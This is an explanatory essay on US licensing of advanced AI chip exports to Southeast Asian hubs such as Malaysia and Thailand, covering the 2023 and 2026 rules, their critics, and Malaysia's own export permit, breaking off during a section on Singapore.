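# Licensing AI chip exports to Malaysia, Thailand and other Southeast Asian hubs

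## How US chip controls reached Southeast Asia

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, the processors used in data centres to train and run large AI models. China is the main target. Some of the chips have reportedly reached Chinese users anyway through Southeast Asia, and the US government has spent several years deciding whether sellers should also need a licence to ship to countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The licences are meant to prevent what export lawyers call diversion, in which goods go to a user, use or country other than the one the seller declared or the government allowed.

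### What the law covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It defines an advanced AI chip by its performance, measured mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800.

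That figure is also the main threshold. The top category in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), 3A090.a, covers every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density (roughly, computing power per unit of chip area) reaches 5.92. The bureau added the density test to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the power of the forbidden ones. A second category, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips. A companion classification, 4A090, covers computers and components that contain controlled chips, so a seller cannot avoid the rules by shipping a whole server.

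An export licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction. Most goods leave the United States without one. When one is required, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Officials start from a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review, so a licence requirement can amount to anything from paperwork to a near-ban. A destination-based requirement depends on the country the chips are going to, whoever buys them. Other requirements depend on who the buyer is or how the buyer will use the chips, so the seller has to find that out.

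US export controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. They cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A distributor in Kuala Lumpur who wants to send a controlled server to Shenzhen needs a US licence, just as a seller in California would. Without the rules on re-exports and transfers, a Chinese buyer could avoid the controls by buying through a willing intermediary abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls can also cover chips made abroad, even if they never enter the United States, if their makers relied on certain US technology, software or equipment.

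Until November 2026, the controls did not cover companies that rented computing time in a foreign data centre and used its chips over a network. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not apply to this kind of rental, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. Under that interpretation, Chinese developers could still rent chips in Malaysia that they were unable to import.

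Diverted chip shipments are hard to pick out in Southeast Asia because large consignments have legitimate commercial reasons to arrive there, and often to leave again. Distributors and server companies in Singapore sell to customers across the region. Malaysia has a large semiconductor assembly and testing industry, as the US-ASEAN Business Council noted in May 2025, and many chip companies rely on factories in the region for packaging, which encases chips for use in devices. Data centres are the newest part of the business. Oracle and other companies have invested heavily in data centres in Malaysia, and chip shipments to the country surged in the first half of 2025.

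### From China to Chinese companies abroad

On 7 October 2022 BIS announced the first controls, which applied only to China. Sellers would need a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to the country. BIS said it feared China would use them to modernise its armed forces, design weapons and extend surveillance of its citizens.

The rule on shipments to China did little to restrict Chinese companies elsewhere. A year later, BIS wrote that credible public reporting had identified Chinese firms buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres outside China. In one of two changes that took effect on 17 November 2023, it extended the destination-based licence requirement to more than 40 countries that it associated with security risks, missile proliferation or US arms embargoes, with a presumption of approval for most buyers there. Malaysia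 and Thailand were not among those countries.

The other change, the headquarters rule, requires a licence for advanced AI chips sold anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS said it wanted to stop such companies from setting up servers in third countries and training their AI models there.

In Malaysia, a locally owned data centre could therefore buy the most powerful Nvidia chips without a licence, while a Chinese-owned one could not. But outside the 40-odd listed countries, the headquarters rule applied only if the seller had "knowledge" that the chips were going to such a company, which under these rules includes awareness that this was highly likely. A front company with a local owner and a plausible business plan would not trigger the rule, so no one would apply for a licence and no official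 would review the sale.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to close that gap worldwide. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the top category of chips to any country, with some exceptions. Buyers from 18 close partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could generally still buy without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. None of the 18 was in Southeast Asia. For a middle group of countries that included Malaysia and Thailand, small orders needed only a notice to BIS. Larger orders counted against a national allocation for 2025 to 2027, and data-centre operators that accepted strict security measures could apply for a validated status that allowed them considerably more. BIS argued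 that a universal requirement would let it scrutinise any risky sale and see where the chips were and who was using them.

US allies, Nvidia and other technology companies objected to the rule. According to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, companies with data-centre projects in countries such as Malaysia, Brazil and India also lobbied against it because it limited how much computing power they could install there. Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The US-ASEAN Business Council welcomed the decision, which it saw as a move from one global system towards separate negotiations with each country.

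The announcement deleted nothing from the regulations, so the worldwide licence requirement remained in them, unenforced, for another 18 months. In practice, most sales to Malaysia and Thailand once again needed no destination-based licence, and the headquarters rule was the main remaining US safeguard.

### The July 2025 draft

The Commerce Department soon drafted narrower controls. Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025), published on 4 July, gave the first public account of them. The department never published the draft, so outsiders know of it only through people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously and warned that the text could still change.

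By their account, given more fully in Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand*, the draft would have restricted AI chip shipments to the two countries to keep China from obtaining the chips through intermediaries there. Officials planned to issue it together with the formal rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule. The controls on China and on the 40-odd countries listed in 2023 would have stayed. In effect, Malaysia and Thailand would have joined that list, while the Diffusion Rule's restrictions on the rest of the world would have ended.

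The sources also described relief for companies with large operations in the two countries. Firms from the United States and a few dozen friendly nations could have kept shipping chips there without a licence for a few months after publication. Other exemptions would have protected supply chains, since chips sent to Malaysia for packaging are then shipped elsewhere. BIS had set a precedent for such exemptions in 2023, when it extended its controls to the 40-odd countries. It issued a temporary general licence that let companies there continue to assemble, test and distribute controlled chips, provided that the rules targeted neither the company doing the work nor the final user.

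Bloomberg's report does not mention a review policy, which would have determined whether the draft mostly added reporting, under a presumption of approval, or stopped data-centre projects, under a presumption of denial. The draft reportedly set no security conditions for US chips in foreign data centres, an issue that mattered a great deal to the Gulf states. It was also unclear whether other countries would follow. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told Congress in June that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American operator ran the data centre and the associated cloud service, but the draft fell far short of such a full system. The law firm Baker Botts, in *U.S. AI Chip Policy*, took the plan as a sign that Washington wanted to steer US investment towards countries whose own export rules matched American ones. Within days, on 14 July, Malaysia began to require permits for exports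 of high-performance US AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025).

Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs* (2025) reported in August that the government had finished its interagency review of the rescission rule in July, and that a BIS official expected the rule to be released soon. It is not public whether the reviewed text still contained the controls on Malaysia and Thailand. The rule was not released, and on 30 October Senator Tom Cotton was still asking Lutnick to deal with smuggling through Malaysia, which Cotton (2025) called "a high-risk transshipment point for illegal chip diversion".

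The department appears to have given no public reason for the delay. The most natural explanation is the trade negotiation with China. On 28 July 2025 the Financial Times reported that BIS had been told to avoid tough moves on China while the two governments talked. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal* (2025) carried a Reuters account of the story, which Reuters could not confirm. The two presidents agreed a trade truce in Busan that October. In January 2026 BIS eased part of the China controls when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with a case-by-case review. A month later, according to Asia Business Daily's *Trump Pauses China-Focused Tech Controls Ahead of April Beijing Visit*, Reuters reported that further measures were on hold, including a ban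 on sales of TP-Link routers. The timing fits this explanation, but none of these reports ties the pause to the Malaysia and Thailand draft, and a rule about two other countries is not obviously a "tough move on China", even if Beijing might have seen it as one.

In August 2025, Collmann Griffin, a former BIS adviser, suggested a different explanation, that Malaysia might have introduced its new permit in return for Washington sparing it the planned restrictions. Griffin stressed that this was speculation, and it would not account for Thailand. The administration also planned to issue the restriction and the rescission together, so a hold on the restriction may have blocked the rescission. That would help explain why the administration took 18 months to repeal a rule it disliked and had already stopped enforcing.

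### A worldwide draft, and a doubt about the old rule

Commerce may also have moved on to a broader rule. On 26 February 2026 it sent a rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Under the project's 2025 entry in the official agenda, Commerce would rescind portions of the AI Diffusion Rule and issue a "more streamlined framework" for exports. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world.

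The draft rule was similar in reach to the rule it was supposed to replace, but its terms were different. An analysis by Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, which drew on press reports, described a tiered system of review. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reported that the draft would have tied exports to investment by foreign companies. After the withdrawal, an administration official said that all discussion of the proposal had been preliminary.

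By this time some exporters had begun to wonder whether the headquarters rule was still in force. In 2023 BIS had placed the rule in the part of its regulations that covers end uses and end users. For the top category of chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to another part and made it one element of the new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 BIS said that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements. An exporter could read this as suspending the whole worldwide licence requirement, including the older headquarters rule. On that reading, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, which had not been possible since November 2023.

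The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected this reading on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the headquarters rule came before the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce the later rule's additions left the headquarters rule in force. Sellers still needed a licence for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the buyer was located. The guidance names no host country, but the doubt had concerned only countries where chip exports needed no licence before 2025, including Malaysia. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners and to consider whether to disclose past sales to the government.

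The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules keep using and servicing chips "until further notice". This looks like an acknowledgement that some chips had already gone to Chinese-owned facilities abroad during the year of doubt, though BIS gave no numbers. The guidance only restored the 2023 position. A seller to a Malaysian or Thai buyer with no known Chinese parent still needed no licence, and the guidance did not cover chip rentals.

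On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and adopted a destination-based licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

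## The case for US licences, and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases its November 2026 rule on a short judgement that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil carry "an unacceptable risk of diversion". In its summary of the same rule, BIS calls the risk only "higher-than-normal".

### The government's argument

The main argument for a licence is that officials check the buyer before the chips leave. Under the headquarters rule, a seller needs a licence only if it knows, or thinks it highly likely, that the buyer has a Chinese parent. A well-prepared front company gives the seller no reason to think so, and no official reviews the sale. With a destination-based licence, the seller has to apply whoever the buyer is. Officials can then ask who owns the company, where it will install the servers, and whether it has enough customers and electricity to use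 them. If the servers later turn up in Shenzhen, investigators also have a named applicant and written statements to check against the facts.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fears that Chinese developers could use this computing power to train and run models that support military and intelligence work, such as weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. In its press release on the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau also said that the United States wanted other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, under Executive Order 14434.) On this account, the licence is meant to screen buyers, and an honest data-centre company in Malaysia should still be able to buy Nvidia chips.

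Politics affected the timing of the rule, which came out on 16 November, just as President Trump set off for China to meet Xi Jinping. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, described a Commerce Department rushing to look tough after press reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. These pressures are a reason to ask how carefully officials compared the evidence on each country, though they do not make the argument for licences wrong.

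### Licences for the five countries

The new requirement covers advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within each of the five countries, so a distributor in Bangkok needs a licence even to sell one of these servers to another company in the city.

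A large group of buyers is exempt. Sellers need no destination-based licence for chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, so the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company qualifies, but a Malaysian-owned company does not. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, wrote that exempt companies must file monthly reports on these sales. Morrison Foerster instead places the duty on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, which would usually be the seller.

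For all other buyers, the effect of the licence requirement depends largely on how officials judge applications. BIS wrote the requirement into section 742.6 of its regulations. In its overview of the rule, BIS promises case-by-case review for a separate control on data centres, described below, but gives no standard for the five countries. If BIS presumed approval, as it did for most buyers in the 40-odd countries it listed in 2023, a typical Malaysian applicant would face little more than a delay. If it presumed denial, few locally owned data centres could expand with American chips.

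The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Commerce says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and consider restricting imports from them, requiring new chip licences or lowering their standing in the US export control system. It may also temporarily ban exports to foreign companies involved in evasion, or put them on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that face special licence requirements. Although Commerce has promised only to consider these steps, a government in the region now has to worry about its general trade with the United States as well as its supply of chips.

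The new rule also affects companies that design chips. BIS already tells chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, unless they can show otherwise in one of several ways. The new rule removes some of those options when the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. A start-up in Singapore that designs its own processors may therefore find it harder to get them made and delivered, even if it buys nothing from Nvidia.

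All this took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented. That is usual for an interim final rule, which an agency can still amend. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It gave qualifying shipments already on their way about a month to arrive.

### The control on data centres with Chinese customers

Licences for the five countries would do little to limit Chinese developers if those developers could rent the same chips from an approved buyer. The second part of the rule covers renting from data centres anywhere outside the United States. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to the companies that the headquarters rule covers, chiefly Chinese ones. "Significant" means a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP.

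A useful comparison for the threshold is Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip introduced in 2022, which performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers.

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Chips needed to reach the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That is about 95 common eight-chip servers. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 330 of them are enough.

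A cluster of 760 H100s is small for a leading developer but still useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100. That cluster totalled about 32 million TPP, well over the limit. But the training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, so a customer renting 750 of these chips, just under the limit, could repeat it in about five months. V3 is now an old model, and leading developers use far larger clusters. The threshold therefore seems low enough to obstruct the training of new leading models, though it still allows smaller projects and the running of finished models.

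Splitting a large order between buildings may not avoid the limit. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", sites that share resources and balance work over a network as if they were one facility. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites check whether BIS would count them together, and consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated companies. It would then have to use each cluster for a separate job, or train its model across data centres that do not work as a unit, which is slow and difficult.

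The control also applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence then, even if it played no part in the original export. A manufacturer cannot avoid the control by putting the chips into a foreign-made product. US export rules normally exempt foreign goods that contain only a small share of controlled American content (the *de minimis* provision), but this exemption does not apply here when the company knows of the prohibited use.

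BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts a person sees. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat. A Chinese-owned video app could therefore keep renting thousands of chips in Malaysia to select clips for its users. But the same chips can train a language model, and a data-centre operator does not always know what a customer is running.

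Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Meeting that deadline depends partly on how quickly BIS processes their applications. Those that continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions".

The legal basis for this is somewhat awkward. The new rule narrows BIS's old position on rented computing power without entirely reversing it, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The licence requirement still formally applies to the export or transfer of chips for a particular use. Morrison Foerster also says the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects with Chinese customers. An operator that relied on the government's old advice would have good reason to dispute any suggestion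 that it had always needed a licence.

The rule goes much further than the July 2025 draft, which, according to press accounts, did not address rented computing power. It also adds three countries, including Singapore, the region's main distribution centre, so a smuggler cannot avoid a licence by moving the paperwork there from Malaysia. The final exemption for companies has no end date, while the draft's lasted a few months, but it covers only American buyers. A Japanese cloud company in Malaysia, which the draft might have exempted for a while, needs a licence from the first day. BIS kept Advanced Compute Manufacturing, a licence exception from the AI Diffusion Rule for chips that companies ship for manufacturing.

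### The objections

Critics can question the evidence for choosing these five countries. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country account of its choice. A busy distribution trade or a large electronics industry does not show that a country tolerates smuggling. The article also raises the question of how much of the problem needs new licences, and how much BIS could solve by enforcing the rules it already had.

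The US government can fairly defend its secrecy, since publishing what it knows about smuggling routes could ruin investigations and warn smugglers. It can also require licences as a precaution without accusing every buyer of a crime. But BIS could have described its criteria without naming suspects. A government that wants to leave the list has no published standard to meet, and other countries cannot easily tell whether they will be added next. This seems a serious weakness in a rule partly meant to change how governments behave.

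The question about enforcing existing rules is harder to settle. A front company that deceives a seller can also try to deceive a licensing officer. Officials have intelligence reports and records of earlier applications that a seller lacks, and they earn no commission on the sale. Whether they use these advantages depends on how much time they have for each case.

That raises doubts about whether BIS can do the work. It now has to judge sales to every non-American buyer in five countries, while data-centre operators around the world seek licences before the February deadline. If its staff cannot keep up, either honest buyers will wait for months or officials will approve applications after a quick look, which would defeat much of the licence's purpose. BIS did not write the rule, according to its own press release, which credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.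 Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The people who will process the applications may therefore have had little say in how many there would be, though an agency can administer a rule that others drafted.

BIS may be able to handle the number of applications, because there are far fewer big orders for AI chips than shipments of ordinary electronics. The exemption for American companies also spares some of the region's largest buyers from applying.

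The same exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. When a customer wants computing power in Malaysia this quarter, an American provider can take delivery of new chips at once, while a local provider has to apply for a licence and wait. The customer may not come back after the local provider gets its licence. The security reason for treating the two differently is that US investigators and courts can easily reach an American parent company, and its chip suppliers have to report the shipments. The exemption also covers only the destination-based licence, so an American-owned data centre in Malaysia is still subject to the rules on Chinese customers.

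This reply is convincing for a large, well-known American company but less so for an obscure one. A smuggler could also set up a US headquarters, and officials would then learn of the sale only from a report. Nor does the reply justify treating Japanese and British companies like an unknown buyer. Even the AI Diffusion Rule generally spared trusted buyers from both countries.

Data-centre operators in the region are likely to bear much of the burden. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) described their industry as booming when the rule appeared, and Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could "snuff out" the boom. In an early effect of the rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the Financial Times reported on 26 November.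 Dell and Supermicro, two of those partners, told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary.

The halt may be less dramatic than it sounds, because the licence requirement took effect the day the rule was published and sellers had to stop most new shipments to non-American buyers until they had licences. Nvidia may have paused only to work out which orders were exempt. If it also held back servers for American companies, it went further than the rule requires, perhaps because a mistake would have done it more harm than a delay.

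By 5 December, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked a larger sum, $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that business was only delayed, which may cost operators very little in the end. Some of it presumably involved Chinese customers, and in those cases the rule is working as intended. BIS could add that operators who depended on such customers had profited from a gap in the controls. Operators with no Chinese customers or owners have a stronger complaint. They still need a licence, because the requirement depends on the country, and they may lose contracts while they wait for officials to clear them.

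Finally, buyers who cannot get American chips may turn to Chinese ones. Nvidia has argued for years that strict controls help Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers win customers abroad. If data centres in Southeast Asia switched, American companies would lose sales and Washington would lose much of its leverage, since it can only attach conditions to chips that people want to buy from American companies. Switching is not easy, however, because operators and their customers have built their software around Nvidia's products. Chinese manufacturers would also need chips to spare after supplying their home market. In May 2025 BIS warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaching US export controls.

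SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models inside China and use data centres abroad to run the finished products, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would increase their demand for whatever chips they can get at home, including Chinese ones. A Malaysian or Thai operator would probably not change supplier over a delay of a few weeks, but might do so after repeated refusals. The risk of losing these customers to Huawei therefore depends heavily on how often BIS approves licences.

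## The case for control by the countries themselves

American officials need the host government's consent to inspect a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand, and they cannot arrest anyone there. If servers vanish from a warehouse in Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre hub, Malaysian customs officers can search the building, police can seize the company's records and a court can jail its directors. A US licence records what the buyer promised, but Washington depends largely on local officials to find out whether the buyer kept that promise.

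In 2026, for example, Indonesian officials acting at the FBI's request raided the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. They found server racks with the chips missing, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. An official in Washington with only the company's paperwork could not have seen that the chips were gone.

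These governments also have a lot of legitimate business to protect. Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion (about US$23 billion) of data-centre investment in the first half of 2026, up from RM1.25 billion in 2021. The 2026 figure was 43.9% of all investment approved in that period. Teoh (2026) reported these figures in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* on 13 November, three days before BIS announced its rule. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had already stalled. A local inspector can tell a working data centre from a shell company by visiting it, whereas a country-wide licensing requirement holds up both until officials in Washington have read their applications.

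The last part of the argument is about whose law applies. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) says the country does not enforce other states' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies to take them into account (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). Malaysia does accept multilateral commitments, such as those against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This distinction is fair, because Malaysia's parliament never voted for the US chip rules, which have changed several times since 2022, and China is one of the country's largest trading partners. A government can reasonably prefer to control the same goods under its own law and in its own courts, as Malaysia has tried to do since July 2025.

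### Malaysia's permit

On 14 July 2025, ten days after Bloomberg reported the US draft on Malaysia and Thailand, Malaysia announced that AI chips leaving the country would need a permit. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) sets out the requirement under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all control that covers unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a prohibited use. The catch-all let Malaysia act at once, even though AI chips were not on its Strategic Items List.

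The directive's definitions match the American ones almost word for word. Its main category, 3U090, uses the same performance thresholds as the US categories 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Other categories cover computers and assemblies that contain such chips, and encryption products that reach the same performance. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt only if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800, so the list includes Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300.

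The thresholds Malaysia copied from the US leave out Nvidia's H20. Nvidia designed the chip for the Chinese market with a TPP of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9, which keeps it just outside both countries' lists. Washington had told Nvidia directly in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, but the Malaysian directive has no equivalent requirement.

An exporter must notify MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before exporting, transhipping or bringing in transit any of these chips if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone intends to use them for a "restricted activity". The act defines this as supporting the development, production, handling, use or spread of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or taking part in transactions with persons engaged in such work. The secretariat then decides whether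 the shipment may go ahead, and if so the exporter applies for a permit.

That application must include a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export classification. This may be the directive's most useful clause, because it lets Malaysia turn away an exporter who lacks the necessary American licence while still saying that it enforces only Malaysian law. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that exporters therefore have to comply with both systems.

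Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, the exporter emails a form giving the chip model, quantity, route and end user, and stating whether that user is a military body or under sanctions. The rules also apply in free industrial and commercial zones, where goods in transit often wait. Exporters should look for warning signs such as shell companies, large orders from unknown firms and far more chips than a data centre has a clear use for.

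A person who knowingly breaks section 12(1) faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both, and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. The maximums are halved for an offence without intent or knowledge. The prison terms are serious, but the company fine, about US$5 million, is less so because about twenty top-end AI servers can cost more.

### All exports, or only suspicious ones

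MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), the press statement issued with the directive, announced that "all" exports, transhipments and transits of these chips needed a permit. The directive itself is narrower. Suppose a distributor in Penang sells 200 H100s to an online retailer in Hangzhou, which wants them for customer service. The sale needs a US licence and, according to the press statement, a Malaysian permit. But if the distributor has no reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction, the directive does not require it to give notice of the sale.

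The law firm Rahmat Lim took the second view. Its *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concluded that, on a plain reading, exporters must give notice only when they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect such a link. It left open whether MITI would demand notice in every case anyway. Baker McKenzie was similarly unsure whether ordinary sales to Chinese technology companies would attract any scrutiny. But the directive is broader than the press statement in one respect, since it applies to chips of any origin and the press statement mentions only those of US origin.

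MITI's guideline leans towards the wider reading. It calls for the form whenever a chip meets the specification or the exporter cannot tell whether it does, and does not mention suspicion at that step. One paragraph of the directive also refers to "any person" who intends to ship the chips. But the offence named in the guideline is failure to comply with section 12(1), which contains the test of knowledge or suspicion. A defence lawyer would have a good argument that a press statement and an FAQ cannot extend an offence beyond what the act covers.

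Prosecutors could respond that the definition includes transactions with persons engaged in weapons work, so a sale to a company that also supplies a missile programme could count even if these chips went into an office building. Prosecutors would still have to show what the exporter knew or had reason to suspect. Many Chinese buyers of AI chips have no visible connection with weapons of mass destruction, and the US government's concerns extend well beyond such weapons.

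Honest companies will probably send in the form to be safe. The president of the Malaysia Semiconductor Industry Association welcomed the permit but wanted to know what companies had to report and what counted as notification, according to Khoo Mohd Sani's *AI Chip Trade Permit Ensures Malaysia's Compliance, Credibility*. A smuggler will not send in anything, so customs law may be the easier tool. Giving false information about such goods is a serious offence under the Customs Act 1967, as MITI reminded companies in November 2026, and the charge does not require a link to weapons.

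### What the permit leaves out

The permit applies only to chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. Companies need no permit or licence to import chips. They also need none to sell them to another company inside the country, which US rules treat as a transfer. A Malaysian data centre can rent its chips to a Chinese customer without telling MITI, because no chip crosses the border.

Malaysia did not require data centres to disclose their end users. Teoh reported industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Not all of that capacity runs AI chips, but the share shows how little of the trade an export permit can cover. As a private condition, Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information on their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services.

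In fairness to Malaysia, US controls did not cover rented computing power in July 2025 either. Malaysia had not restricted a business that the US treated as lawful and that brought in a great deal of investment.

### What followed

MITI described the directive as a stopgap while it reviewed whether to put the chips on the Strategic Items List. Listing them would remove most of the legal doubt, because a listed item needs a permit regardless of what the exporter suspects. The directive's December 2025 update still described the chips as unlisted, and there is no public sign that Malaysia has listed them since. The law firm DNH mentions amendments to the Strategic Trade Act proposed in 2026 but does not say how they would affect chips.

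MITI does not appear to have published the number of notifications, permits or refusals, and no prosecution under the directive seems to have been reported. The lack of reported prosecutions could mean that the permit requirement deterred smugglers or that officials rarely looked for them, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Malaysia also promised to cooperate with the United States on export controls in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade that the two governments signed in October 2025. The promise is in tension with MITI's position on unilateral controls. It also binds only the governments, and gives customs officers no new powers until Malaysia changes its own law.

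The Megaspeed affair tested the system in November 2026. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" and no formal request from a foreign authority. Three days later MITI announced that it was checking with the customs department whether chips imported by Megaspeed and Speedmatrix had left the country and, if so, whether the shipments were legal. It added that officials' visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine monitoring and had not cleared anyone. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that a deputy minister told parliament on 19 November that Malaysia would conduct its own review under domestic law. The article links to an earlier report that police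 had been investigating alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025.

Malaysia then began to deal with the missing information. The government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The planned disclosure rules would not require operators to declare chips that fall outside US controls, Johari said in The Star's *Johari* (2026). Malaysian officials would therefore collect information according to an American list. Johari added that the ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China.

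On 1 December Johari asked Washington for a list of the firms importing the chips, telling parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the new US rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) and The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported the request. Malaysia had also told data centres not to do business with Megaspeed and its affiliates, which the United States had just blacklisted. But on the same day Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim rejected any conditions that would stop China or other countries from investing and producing chips in Malaysia.

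### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

Singapore's main statute, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act of 2002, resembles Malaysia's. It covers exports, transhipment, transit and brokering, and has a catch-all for weapons of mass destruction. Singapore appears to have issued no special directive on AI chips. Its prosecutors have instead used fraud law, charging three men in 2025 with deceiving server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. The crime in such a case is lying to the supplier, so prosecutors don't have to prove a link to weapons or enforce a US rule. Fraud law would not cover a sale made openly to a Chinese company, however.

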